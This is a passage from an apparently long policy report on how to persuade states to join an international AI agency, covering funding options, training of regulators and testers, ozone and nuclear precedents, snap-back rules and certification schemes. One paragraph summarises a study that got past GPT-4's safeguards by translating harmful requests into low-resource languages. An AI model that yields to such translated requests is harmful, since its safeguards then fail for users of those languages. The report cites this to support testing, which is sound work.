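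In July 2025, Secretary-General Guterres raised the figure in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), suggesting an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion from governments, foundations and companies. Over two to four years, the money would take the least-equipped countries from almost no AI capacity to a national strategy, some basic computing and a few pilot projects. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

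If 50 states shared $3 billion over four years, each would get $15 million a year, slightly less than the $19 million a year that the developing state in the invented example needs before it will join.

The fund did not exist by the autumn of 2026. After his 2025 report, Guterres said that he would "soon" begin consulting governments and donors, according to a United Nations transcript. In July 2026, The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would present recommendations "soon". In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, was still asking governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI". In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) described the fund as one that Guterres "has called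 for". A cheaper plan, a UN-supported network of training centres, has moved faster, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it.

Governments and companies have begun to provide money outside the UN. The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025, and a year later an official said that just over 10 per cent was "being currently deployed", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). Much of the money is export finance, including loans to governments that buy from Emirati companies, so it is worth less to the recipient than a grant of the same size. The Decoder reported that Google announced a $120 million fund in September 2024 for AI education through non-profits.

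### Levies and shares of profits

Guterres hopes that technology companies will volunteer part of the money. He suggests that a group of large platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower rate. He points to Unitaid, a health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, from a charge on airline tickets. France and some other governments require airlines to collect that charge, whereas the platforms' donations would be voluntary.

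Companies have a poor record of voluntary giving to the UN. The advisory body found that the Joint SDG Fund, which pools money for the UN's development goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Private companies had given it $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023.

A more ambitious idea is to claim a share of future AI profits now, while nobody knows who will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach an extraordinary share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent on profits in the next band.

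With world output at about $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion. A company with a profit of $300 billion would owe 1 per cent of $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. With a profit of $1.5 trillion it would owe

1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $300 billion = $70.8 billion.

Because the threshold is far away, the clause costs a company almost nothing to sign, but it also gives a developing state nothing to spend for years. A company could also move its profits into a subsidiary that had not signed. An agency could add such a clause to its offer, but a finance minister deciding whether to join next year would probably value it at close to zero. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation received about a quarter of the company. That is a large claim on AI profits, but the foundation's own board decides who benefits.

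Creditors could also offer debt relief on the day a state joins. Guterres proposes that they cancel debts if the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI skills and equipment. The relief is worth its full face value only if the debtor would otherwise have repaid the debt. China is a major lender to poor countries, so debt relief would be a natural way for it to contribute.

### Yearly pledges and compulsory dues

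At a pledging conference, each government announces what it will give and can announce less next time. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, raises money this way. At the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, governments pledged $50.2 million, a sixth of the fund's annual target of at least $300 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Spain promised over half of it, while the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia promised nothing. These were the pledges as of 17 November, and the fund said it would add any later ones, according to Lee (2026), in *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*.

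If an AI fund did equally badly, p in the joining condition would be about one in six. The sponsors would have to promise each state $114 million a year to make the offer worth $19 million. After a few years of broken promises, nobody would believe the larger figure either.

Pledges that cover several years work better. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, asks donors for four years at a time. allAfrica's *CBD COP17* reported that the facility has pledges of close to $4.4 billion for July 2026 to June 2030, or about $1.1 billion a year. Donors to a vaccine finance scheme made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, and this nearly doubled the funds of the vaccine alliance Gavi in its first five years. Guterres suggests similar bonds for AI.

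Compulsory contributions would, in principle, be even more reliable. The UN divides its regular budget by a scale of assessments based mainly on national income. No state pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent. The table applies the scale for 2025–2027 to an AI fund of $1 billion a year.

| Contributor | Share | All pay ($m) | United States out, others cover the gap ($m) | United States and China out, others cover the gap ($m) |
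|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 220.0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 20.004% | 200.0 | 256.5 | 0 |
| Japan | 6.930% | 69.3 | 88.8 | 119.5 |
| Germany | 5.692% | 56.9 | 73.0 | 98.1 |
| Britain | 3.991% | 39.9 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
| France | 3.858% | 38.6 | 49.5 | 66.5 |
| Brazil | 1.411% | 14.1 | 18.1 | 24.3 |
| India | 1.106% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 19.1 |
| A least developed country, at most | 0.010% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

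If everyone paid, 50 recipients would get $20 million each, and the state in the invented example would be barely willing to join. If the United States didn't pay and nobody made up the difference, the fund would have $780 million, each recipient would get $15.6 million, and the same state would stay out.

The United States is quite likely to stay out, given the White House's opposition to global governance of AI. If the other members covered its share in proportion to their own, China would pay more than a quarter of the budget and would surely expect matching influence. Germany and Japan might prefer a smaller fund.

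When the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the remaining members raised their own dues by 20 per cent. The United States left a year later without paying about $260 million that it owed.

Compulsory dues are a legal debt, but nobody can force a state to pay them. Under the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, and governments with small arrears usually pay in time to avoid that. The largest contributor, the United States, can still do great damage by paying late. Early in 2026 it owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion. For an AI fund, dues would probably be the better commitment from middle-sized donors, while a multi-year pledge would probably be the most that an American administration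 would accept.

Voluntary funding also gives donors a say in how it is spent. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* warns that any voluntary AI fund needs protection against conflicts of interest, and notes that the UN's digital technology office relies heavily on voluntary funding. A fund that depended on donations from AI developers would have a conflict of interest in training the people who regulate them.

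### Whom to train

Poor countries have few people who could deal with an AI agency. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to Guterres's report. Four kinds of specialist would help them.

Regulators would decide which AI products a country's hospitals, banks and police may use. They need enough technical knowledge to read a foreign developer's test report and notice what it leaves out. They would also handle the agency's paperwork.

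Model testers would check how a system behaves locally. A developer in San Francisco may never have tried its safeguards in Zulu. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Guarani. 79 per cent of the requests got past the safeguards in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model and developers have since improved their safeguards, but the method is still a sensible check. A tester in Durban could use it to find faults that also affect users elsewhere, which is one of the few ways a developing state can add to other countries' safety by joining.

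Incident responders would repair systems after an attack or a failure. Costa Rica's experience in 2022 shows that they also need an operational plan and a budget. Engineers would adapt existing models to local languages, run the country's computers and maintain what foreign projects leave behind.

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, and asks governments to ensure that "countries across all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Kenya and South Africa endorsed the call, which does not specify an amount of funding.

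Small countries could share specialists. The East African Community's aviation safety agency, for example, lets member states draw on a common pool of inspectors. Ten governments that can't each retain five good model testers might be able to retain fifteen together.

### Short courses and emigration

A two-week course can teach an official what questions to ask a supplier, but not how to run a test that a developer would take seriously. According to Guterres's report, more than 87 per cent of graduates of a German course for policymakers had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The report gives no source for the figure, and a government can publish a strategy without having anyone who can carry it out.

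Most grants last one to three years, while building an institution takes about a decade, according to a white paper by Emirates Foundation, Oliver Wyman and the office of a UAE envoy. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports that the paper raises concerns about the technicians and local firms who keep systems running after a pilot project ends. The chairs of the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI similarly called for "capacity, not access alone", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

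People who finish longer training can emigrate. When the UN advisory body asked about 70 experts to rate barriers to using AI in poorer countries, emigration of trained staff scored 4.37 out of 5, almost as high as lack of compute at 4.44. For comparison, Michael Clemens and Gunilla Pettersson estimated in *New Data on African Health Professionals Abroad* (2008) that about a fifth of African-born doctors were working in rich countries in 2000.

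Emigration may also encourage training. When the United States made it easier for foreign nurses to get visas, many more Filipinos studied nursing, and Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that the Philippines gained nine licensed nurses for each one who left. This increase depended on hundreds of private nursing schools that could expand quickly. Malawi has nothing comparable for AI training, so it would probably just lose its AI specialists.

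Suppose a country trains 20 specialists and a share e of them leave each year. After t years,

20 × (1 − e)^t

remain. If 15 per cent leave each year, 9 are left after five years. If 30 per cent leave, about 3 are left. A one-off course is therefore mostly wasted, but keeping the team at full strength is cheap. At 15 per cent, the agency would have to train three replacements a year. If a year's fellowship costs $60,000 and a salary supplement of $30,000 persuades people to stay, the yearly bill is

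3 × $60,000 + 20 × $30,000 = $780,000.

For 50 states that comes to $39 million, or 4 per cent of a $1 billion fund. These figures are assumptions, but even at three times the price, training would cost far less than the chips in a compute pool large enough to persuade states to join. However, salary supplements cause resentment among colleagues who don't get them.

Training can also lower the cost of joining. If training cut the developing state's compliance cost from $30 million a year to $20 million, the offer needed to make the state join would fall from $19 million to $9 million.

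The agency could also hire the people it trains. Since 1983 the IAEA has run a traineeship of about ten months that teaches nuclear inspection to young professionals from developing countries, and some of them later became inspectors. An AI agency would need staff whom both the United States and China could accept, and the two might well agree more easily on a Ghanaian or Uruguayan inspector than on a French one.

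### The ozone fund and its two largest recruits

The best precedent for paying states to join is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. China and India stayed out of the treaty in 1987. They used little of the banned chemicals per person, but both expected to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Even if rich states had ended their own production, the ozone layer could still have thinned.

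The members agreed to set up the fund in London in June 1990. The Bush administration had opposed it and gave way shortly before the meeting, on the understanding that the fund would set no precedent for other problems. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and the budget rose to $240 million.

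The increase protected the countries that were already receiving money. If the AI fund gives 50 states $20 million each, its budget is $1 billion. If ten more states join and the budget stays the same, each share falls to $16.7 million, and states like the one in the invented example would want to leave. Raising the budget by $20 million for each new member avoids this.

Donors have paid into the ozone fund for more than three decades. They split the cost roughly in proportion to their UN dues, with developing countries exempt, and agreed to a record $965 million for 2024–2026. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million, in instalments tied to results, to close their factories making CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. China stopped ordinary production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

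Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that emissions of one CFC from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had detected the gas. China cracked down, and emissions fell again.

An AI agency could copy the ozone fund's instalments and growing budget, but it would be paying for something different. The ozone fund could calculate the cost of converting a given factory, and donors knew that the treaty would fail without China and India. Most developing states have no dangerous AI programme to convert, so donors have less reason to pay. Air samples also wouldn't reveal a hidden training run, so the agency would have to tie payments to things it can see, such as a working regulator, records of who rents a country's data centres, or open access for inspectors.

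### Peaceful nuclear technology as a promise

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons help with civil nuclear technology. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It does not specify an amount, a supplier or a deadline.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive technology. Many developing states saw this as a breach of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the exporters thought unrestricted sales would defeat the treaty's purpose. Iran has cited the same article to defend its uranium enrichment.

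The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that governments strike a similar bargain for AI by linking rules on AI risks to equitable access. If a treaty promised "the fullest possible" access to AI, a member could claim a right to train frontier models. Drafters would do better to list what each member will receive.

The IAEA provides much of the practical help through its technical cooperation programme, which supports cancer treatment, crop breeding, water surveys, the control of insect pests and some work on nuclear power. The agency's compulsory budget is over €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for inspections. Technical cooperation has a separate voluntary fund with a target of a little over €90 million a year, and each member has a suggested share based on the UN scale. In most recent years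 members have paid more than 90 per cent of the target, so a voluntary fund with a published share for each state can do far better than the Adaptation Fund.

€90 million spread over about 150 recipients is about €600,000 each. That alone can't have persuaded many governments to give up nuclear weapons. Some of the money also went to countries outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan, because they belonged to the IAEA. Developing states still value the programme, and they have often insisted that spending on it grow along with spending on inspections. An AI agency should expect the same demand and might as well link the two in its budget from the start.

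### Whether civil nuclear help spread the bomb

The strongest warning against such offers comes from Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a statistical study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

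India fits his argument. The United States trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers in the two decades before India's 1974 nuclear test. The plutonium for the test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others challenged the study in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange of letters with Fuhrmann. One objection is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil technology, so the help may not have caused the weapons programmes. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb, and all 10 sign cooperation agreements as cover. Of the other 90, 45 also sign. Five of the 10 then start weapons programmes, and no other country does. Among the 55 countries that received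 help, 9 per cent started a programme, compared with none of the other 45, even though the help made no difference.

Kroenig objected that the type of help matters. He found that sensitive assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, spread nuclear weapons, while ordinary civil cooperation did not. Fuhrmann replied to his critics and stood by his result.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow sorted the IAEA's technical cooperation by subject. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They did not find this for the rest of the programme. The help may not have caused the difference, since governments propose the projects themselves and one that already wants a bomb will ask for fuel-cycle work.

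All these studies rely on few cases. Only about a dozen states began a serious weapons programme between 1950 and 2000. Over roughly 6,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), each country's chance of starting one was about 0.2 per cent a year. If help tripled that risk, it would still be only 0.6 per cent. Reclassifying two or three countries could change the estimate a good deal. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civil programmes also restrain governments from seeking weapons, because outsiders are more likely to notice a secret project and sanctions would hurt the country more.

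There is stronger evidence for the narrower finding that help close to the fuel cycle is risky. Fuhrmann's claim about training in general is harder to establish, because the effects of training are harder to separate from the motives of the countries that asked for it.

### Training in testing and training in building

Teaching people to run very large training jobs is the AI equivalent of helping a state with the nuclear fuel cycle. The work includes keeping thousands of chips running together for weeks, preparing the data, and recovering when a run fails. Few people outside the leading companies know how to do this well. A developing state doesn't need these skills to build an AI farming adviser that speaks Chichewa, so the agency can leave them out of its training without disadvantaging that state.

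Testing is much safer to teach but not harmless. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester has to try hard to get past its safeguards, as a criminal would. Incident response similarly overlaps with hacking.

| Training | What someone could misuse | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and applying rules | Very little, though a government could use the rules for censorship | Publish the course |
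| Running standard tests | Very little | Publish the course |
| Getting past a model's safeguards | The same methods work for criminals | Use older or harmless models, and check who attends |
| Responding to cyberattacks | Some of the skills also suit attackers | Teach mainly detection and repair |
| Adapting existing models | Removing safeguards from open-weight models | Accept the risk, because free courses already teach this |
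| Running very large training jobs | Building a dangerous model outside the rules | Leave it out |

When testing whether an AI model would help someone make biological weapons, the questions and answers can themselves be dangerous. The agency could run those tests itself and give governments only the results, while training local testers to test models on fraud, medical advice and local languages.

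Training probably adds less risk in AI than it did in nuclear physics. In the 1950s a government could hardly train a reactor engineer without foreign help, whereas anyone can now learn to adapt an open-weight model from free material online. But the nuclear studies count weapons programmes run by states, because only states could build a bomb. One graduate of an AI course could do harm without any government's support, and a data set of state programmes would not show it.

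The nuclear programmes that worried Brown and Kaplow needed both skilled people and fissile material. A dangerous training run needs both engineers and compute, so the agency should watch for states receiving the two together. With a compute pool of the sizes worked out above, one state could use its share to break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within weeks or months. A state that also received training in how to use its whole share at once would have both the skills and the means, much as with the fuel-cycle projects. The agency could avoid this by limiting the size of each job on the pool.

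## Putting the offers together and making them believed

None of the seven offers appeals strongly to both a rival AI power and a developing state. The ratings below assume that the United States and its allies sponsor the agency, which makes China the rival.

| Offer | Appeal to the rival power | Appeal to a developing state | Cost to sponsors | Credibility | Spread risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
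| Chip relief | Medium: companies want the chips, but Beijing would rather build its own | Low: few could pay for or power many | High: it shortens the American lead | Low: Washington keeps changing its licences | High: buyers keep the chips, and Chinese developers publish weights |
| A say in the rules | High, if the rules bind American companies | Medium: it matters most for how the agency spends money | Medium: vetoes can weaken the rules | High: a treaty fixes the seats | Low: board papers may leak |
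| Mutual inspection | High: neither power can otherwise see inside the other's data centres | Low: it gets the protection without joining | Medium: inspectors may learn secrets | Medium: each side can stop if the other does, but any quarrel could end it | Low, while inspectors check only hardware |
| Compute | Low: it has far more of its own | Medium: useful, but only with engineers and internet access | Medium: about $220 million a year for 50 states at 200 chips each, but roughly $1 billion or more if compute alone had to persuade them to join | Medium: hours are easy to deliver and easy to cut off | Medium: states can resell hours or save them up for one large run |
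| Model access | Low: it has its own models | High for cyber defence, low for ordinary chatbots | Low for cyber defence ($2 million a state), medium with an assistant for public workers | Low: Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026 | Low for hosted models, high for weights |
| Money | Low: it would be a donor | High: a government can spend it on almost anything | Medium: about $1 billion a year for 50 states | Low for yearly pledges, medium for pledges over several years | Low: it buys little that is dangerous |
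| Training | Low: it trains its own people | Medium: specialists are scarce, but many emigrate | Low: about $40 million a year for 50 states | High: it is cheap, and nobody can take it back | Low, if it leaves out very large training runs |

Chip relief scores worst on cost, credibility and spread, so sponsors should offer it late and in small amounts. Training is cheap, believable and fairly safe, but too small to persuade a government by itself. Any workable package therefore has to combine several offers, and their order matters.

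### Whom to bring in first

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for a developer somewhere else to catch up. On those estimates, any protection from the agency would depend on the two powers in its early years and on other states after that.

Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²² three years from now. A state with the 200-chip share of the compute pool described earlier could then reach that ability in a little over five days, compared with 145 days now. So the agency can start without most developing states, but it probably has only a few years to bring them in.

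The treaty also needs a rule about when it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 ratifications, including industrialised states that together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with 36 per cent, refused to join in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

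An AI treaty could use shares of compute in the same way. By the 2025 estimate, the United States has about 75 per cent, China 15 and everyone else 10. Any threshold above 85 per cent would require both powers to join, so the treaty could not bind one without the other. However, each could hold out for better terms, as Russia did.

Splitting the treaty would reduce this problem. The limits on training AI models could take effect once both powers ratified, while the fund, the training programs and the testing standards could start after, say, 30 ratifications. Developing states would then receive some benefits even if Washington and Beijing had not yet ratified.

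### What to keep for members

An offer gives a state a reason to join only if the state cannot get the same thing outside the agency. The value V in the joining condition is therefore the difference in value between what a state would receive as a member and as a non-member. If an agency gives a ministry hosted models worth $20 million to it, and the ministry would otherwise have found a free substitute worth $8 million to it, V is $12 million.

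Sponsors can reserve money, board seats, chip licences and restricted cyber models for members, but not open-weight models or published course material. Software repairs and warnings about incidents should go to everyone, even though sponsors could withhold them. If the agency found a flaw in hospital software and told only members, infected machines in other countries could still attack members' networks.

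Belfield suggests that an international agency should both promote access to AI and develop safeguards. The agency can do both without making access conditional on accepting the safeguards, but then access gives nobody a reason to accept them.

### Releasing benefits in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path of six stages. The United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They then give each other yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and notice of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used, then put the full treaty into force. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

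The path mostly lists obligations, though its second stage includes shared resources for other countries. Sponsors could attach a benefit to each obligation.

| Step | What a rival power does | What it receives | What a developing state does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its large data centres | The other power's declaration | Appoints a regulator and lists its data centres | Training and a first grant |
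| 2 | Opens one commercial site | A visit to the other's site and a first batch of chips, or a year of assured mineral supplies | Passes a law requiring data centres to know their customers | Cyber defence models and a second grant |
| 3 | Accepts random inspections and the limit on training | The same inspections of its rival, and new batches each year | Admits inspectors and reports on who rents compute | Compute hours and yearly grants |
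| 4 | Lets the agency track newly made chips | Chip purchases without case-by-case review | Punishes companies that break the rules | The same |

A developing state gets its first grant before it has done much, because it cannot pay a regulator's staff out of money it will receive later. If it spends the grant and does nothing, the sponsors lose one instalment. Rival powers do not need money in advance, so each of their steps can be a direct exchange.

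### Writing a snap-back that works

A snap-back is a rule, fixed in advance, that withdraws a benefit when its conditions are broken. The best-known example is from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, any participating government could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent it.

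The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but still tried to use the deal's rule for restoring UN sanctions in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran kept what its engineers had learned about advanced centrifuges during the previous ten years.

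An AI agency could copy the default, under which the benefit stops unless members vote to continue it. It would also have to decide whether a sponsor that has left the agency or broken its own promises can still complain. The agency would depend on the states that supply the benefit to cut it off.

How strongly a snap-back deters cheating depends on how much the sponsors can still take away. Suppose a member gains G by breaking the rules, the agency notices with probability d, and the sponsors can withdraw a share w of an offer worth V. Breaking the rules does not pay if

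d × w × V > G

Suppose an offer is worth 60 to a member, cheating would gain it 20, and it has an even chance of being caught. The offer deters cheating only if w, the share of its value that the member loses when caught, exceeds two-thirds. A hosted model easily meets that test, because the provider can close the account within hours and the member loses nearly all the future value. If the sponsors deliver all the chips at once, they have nothing left to withhold, and w is zero.

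Instalments help only for a while. If the chips come in five equal batches, the sponsors can still withhold four-fifths of the offer after the first batch, and the left side of the inequality is 24. After the second batch it falls to 18, and cheating becomes worthwhile. An agency that keeps supplying new chips as old ones age always has something to withhold.

| Benefit | How fast sponsors can withdraw it | What the member keeps |
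|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Hours | Answers it already has |
| Rented compute | Hours | Models it has trained |
| Chips that need a renewed permit | Days or weeks, if nobody disables the lock | The hardware |
| Delivered chips | Never, though new chips, repairs and software updates can stop | Several years of use |
| Downloaded weights | Never | Everything |
| Grants | At the next payment | Money already spent |
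| Training | Never | The skills |

For chips, the sponsors also have to detect any breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls assume somebody can check how a buyer uses its chips and detect diversion after the sale, but provide no means of doing either.

Scher and colleagues list stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several states renew their permits. They leave both out of their draft in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. Few governments would run a power grid or an army on chips that other states could disable, so these controls suit commercial data centres better.

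A snap-back that is too broad hurts people who did nothing wrong, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models did. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), even the company's own foreign employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. An agency could avoid this by giving each member government separate accounts, so that a provider could close one ministry's access without cutting off the country's hospitals.

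Members also need protection against sponsors who withdraw a benefit for unrelated reasons. The agency could allow withdrawal only after its inspectors find a violation and the member has had a short time to fix it. The benefit would return automatically once the inspectors confirm the fix. If a sponsor stops delivery without such a finding, the member's matching obligations should lapse. India's right to "corrective measures" in its nuclear safeguards agreement is a weak version of this.

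### The certification proposal

Sponsors can also increase what a state loses by staying out. In the invented example, a developing state loses 40 by joining and gains 1 in safety, so it joins without any offer if it would lose at least 39 from exclusion, instead of the 20 assumed so far. Sponsors lose little from exclusion as long as it works, but they need most of the world's suppliers and large markets to take part.

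*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency based on this idea, the International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulators enforce them. Certified states would import AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified, and would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. States would need certification to buy those inputs, but it would not guarantee a sale.

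The paper also considers making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Each government usually hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to act together.

Similar systems exist in aviation and finance. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered India's safety rating because India's regulator fell short of international standards, which prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of states with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital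 Flows* (2021) that a listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

Broader evidence also supports linking safety rules to trade. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that trade and finance treaties did better than others, and that enforcement was the only design choice that might improve the rest. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since governments may sign trade treaties mainly where they already agree.

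Customs officers cannot see whether AI was used to make a product. A model trained in an uncertified country might help design a refrigerator without leaving any trace in it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods and expect export control systems to evolve. The forestry industry certifies each company that handles a log, but a model can be sent over a cable without anyone recording the transfer. The rule could probably cover AI models and online services, which have identifiable sellers, but it would not work for ordinary goods.

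Another objection is that the restrictions would break trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that states could make them compatible, and one precedent supports this. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the way Washington applied the ban, but in 2001 they accepted a more flexible version. An AI rule would similarly have to accept different national methods that achieve the same safety.

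Poor states could fail certification because they cannot afford a regulator. The paper's answer is that the organisation could monitor companies for any government that asked, which would lower the compliance cost C. The home state would still have to impose the penalties.

The hardest problem is a great power failing certification. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, members would have to stop importing most of the leading AI models. Many would leave instead, and the authors concede that the exit of a few key markets could lead others to follow. Certification is therefore likely to discipline Malaysia or Kenya but not the United States or China.

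### The US–China-led treaty

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, whose institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, starts with the United States and China, the two powers that certification cannot discipline. They would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Council members would also pay the regular budget, so other states would join without paying dues.

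Access to chips is the main incentive. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to non-members would be denied by default. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent computing from members under the agency's monitoring, though members could cut this off too.

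The same draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence, whether or not the state concerned has joined. Scher and colleagues describe being able to own chips without provoking such a response as a positive incentive, but most governments outside the Council would see this as a threat.

A state that left would also have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking tools. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. But governments know they could not easily reverse a decision to join, and this raises the strategic loss L.

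The rules would apply to much more than frontier AI. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The 200 H200s in a state's share of the compute pool are more than 12 times that limit. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing, every training run above 10²² FLOP. If India's Sarvam ran its 4,096 subsidised chips continuously for six months, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the threshold for the proposed ban. The technical staff could allow exceptions for uses they consider safe, but either power could veto any exception.

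An Indian official would object that two foreign governments would decide whether India may train its own language model. The draft's reply is that the Council can expand and that a small group can change rules quickly. That may satisfy India if it gets a seat, but it offers nothing to a state that will never get one.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, but argue that a race to superintelligence is worse for everyone because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would, they think, justify stopping. A reader who puts the chance far lower has little reason to accept that loss, so the disagreement is mainly about B, the value of the other side's restraint.

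The authors argue that governments should not wait for clearer danger, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and chips will keep spreading in the meantime. This is their most persuasive reply to an objection, since monitoring would be harder if it started late. They are less convincing about authoritarian abuse. They expect that uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more, and they suggest safeguards against misuse, but two governments would still be tracking researchers around the world. They also concede that the political will for the treaty did not exist.

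The two proposals could complement each other. Certification needs large markets to act together, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve. Denying chips to a state is also less effective without China's cooperation, because a state that American allies refuse to supply can ask Huawei instead.

### Where the two audiences interfere

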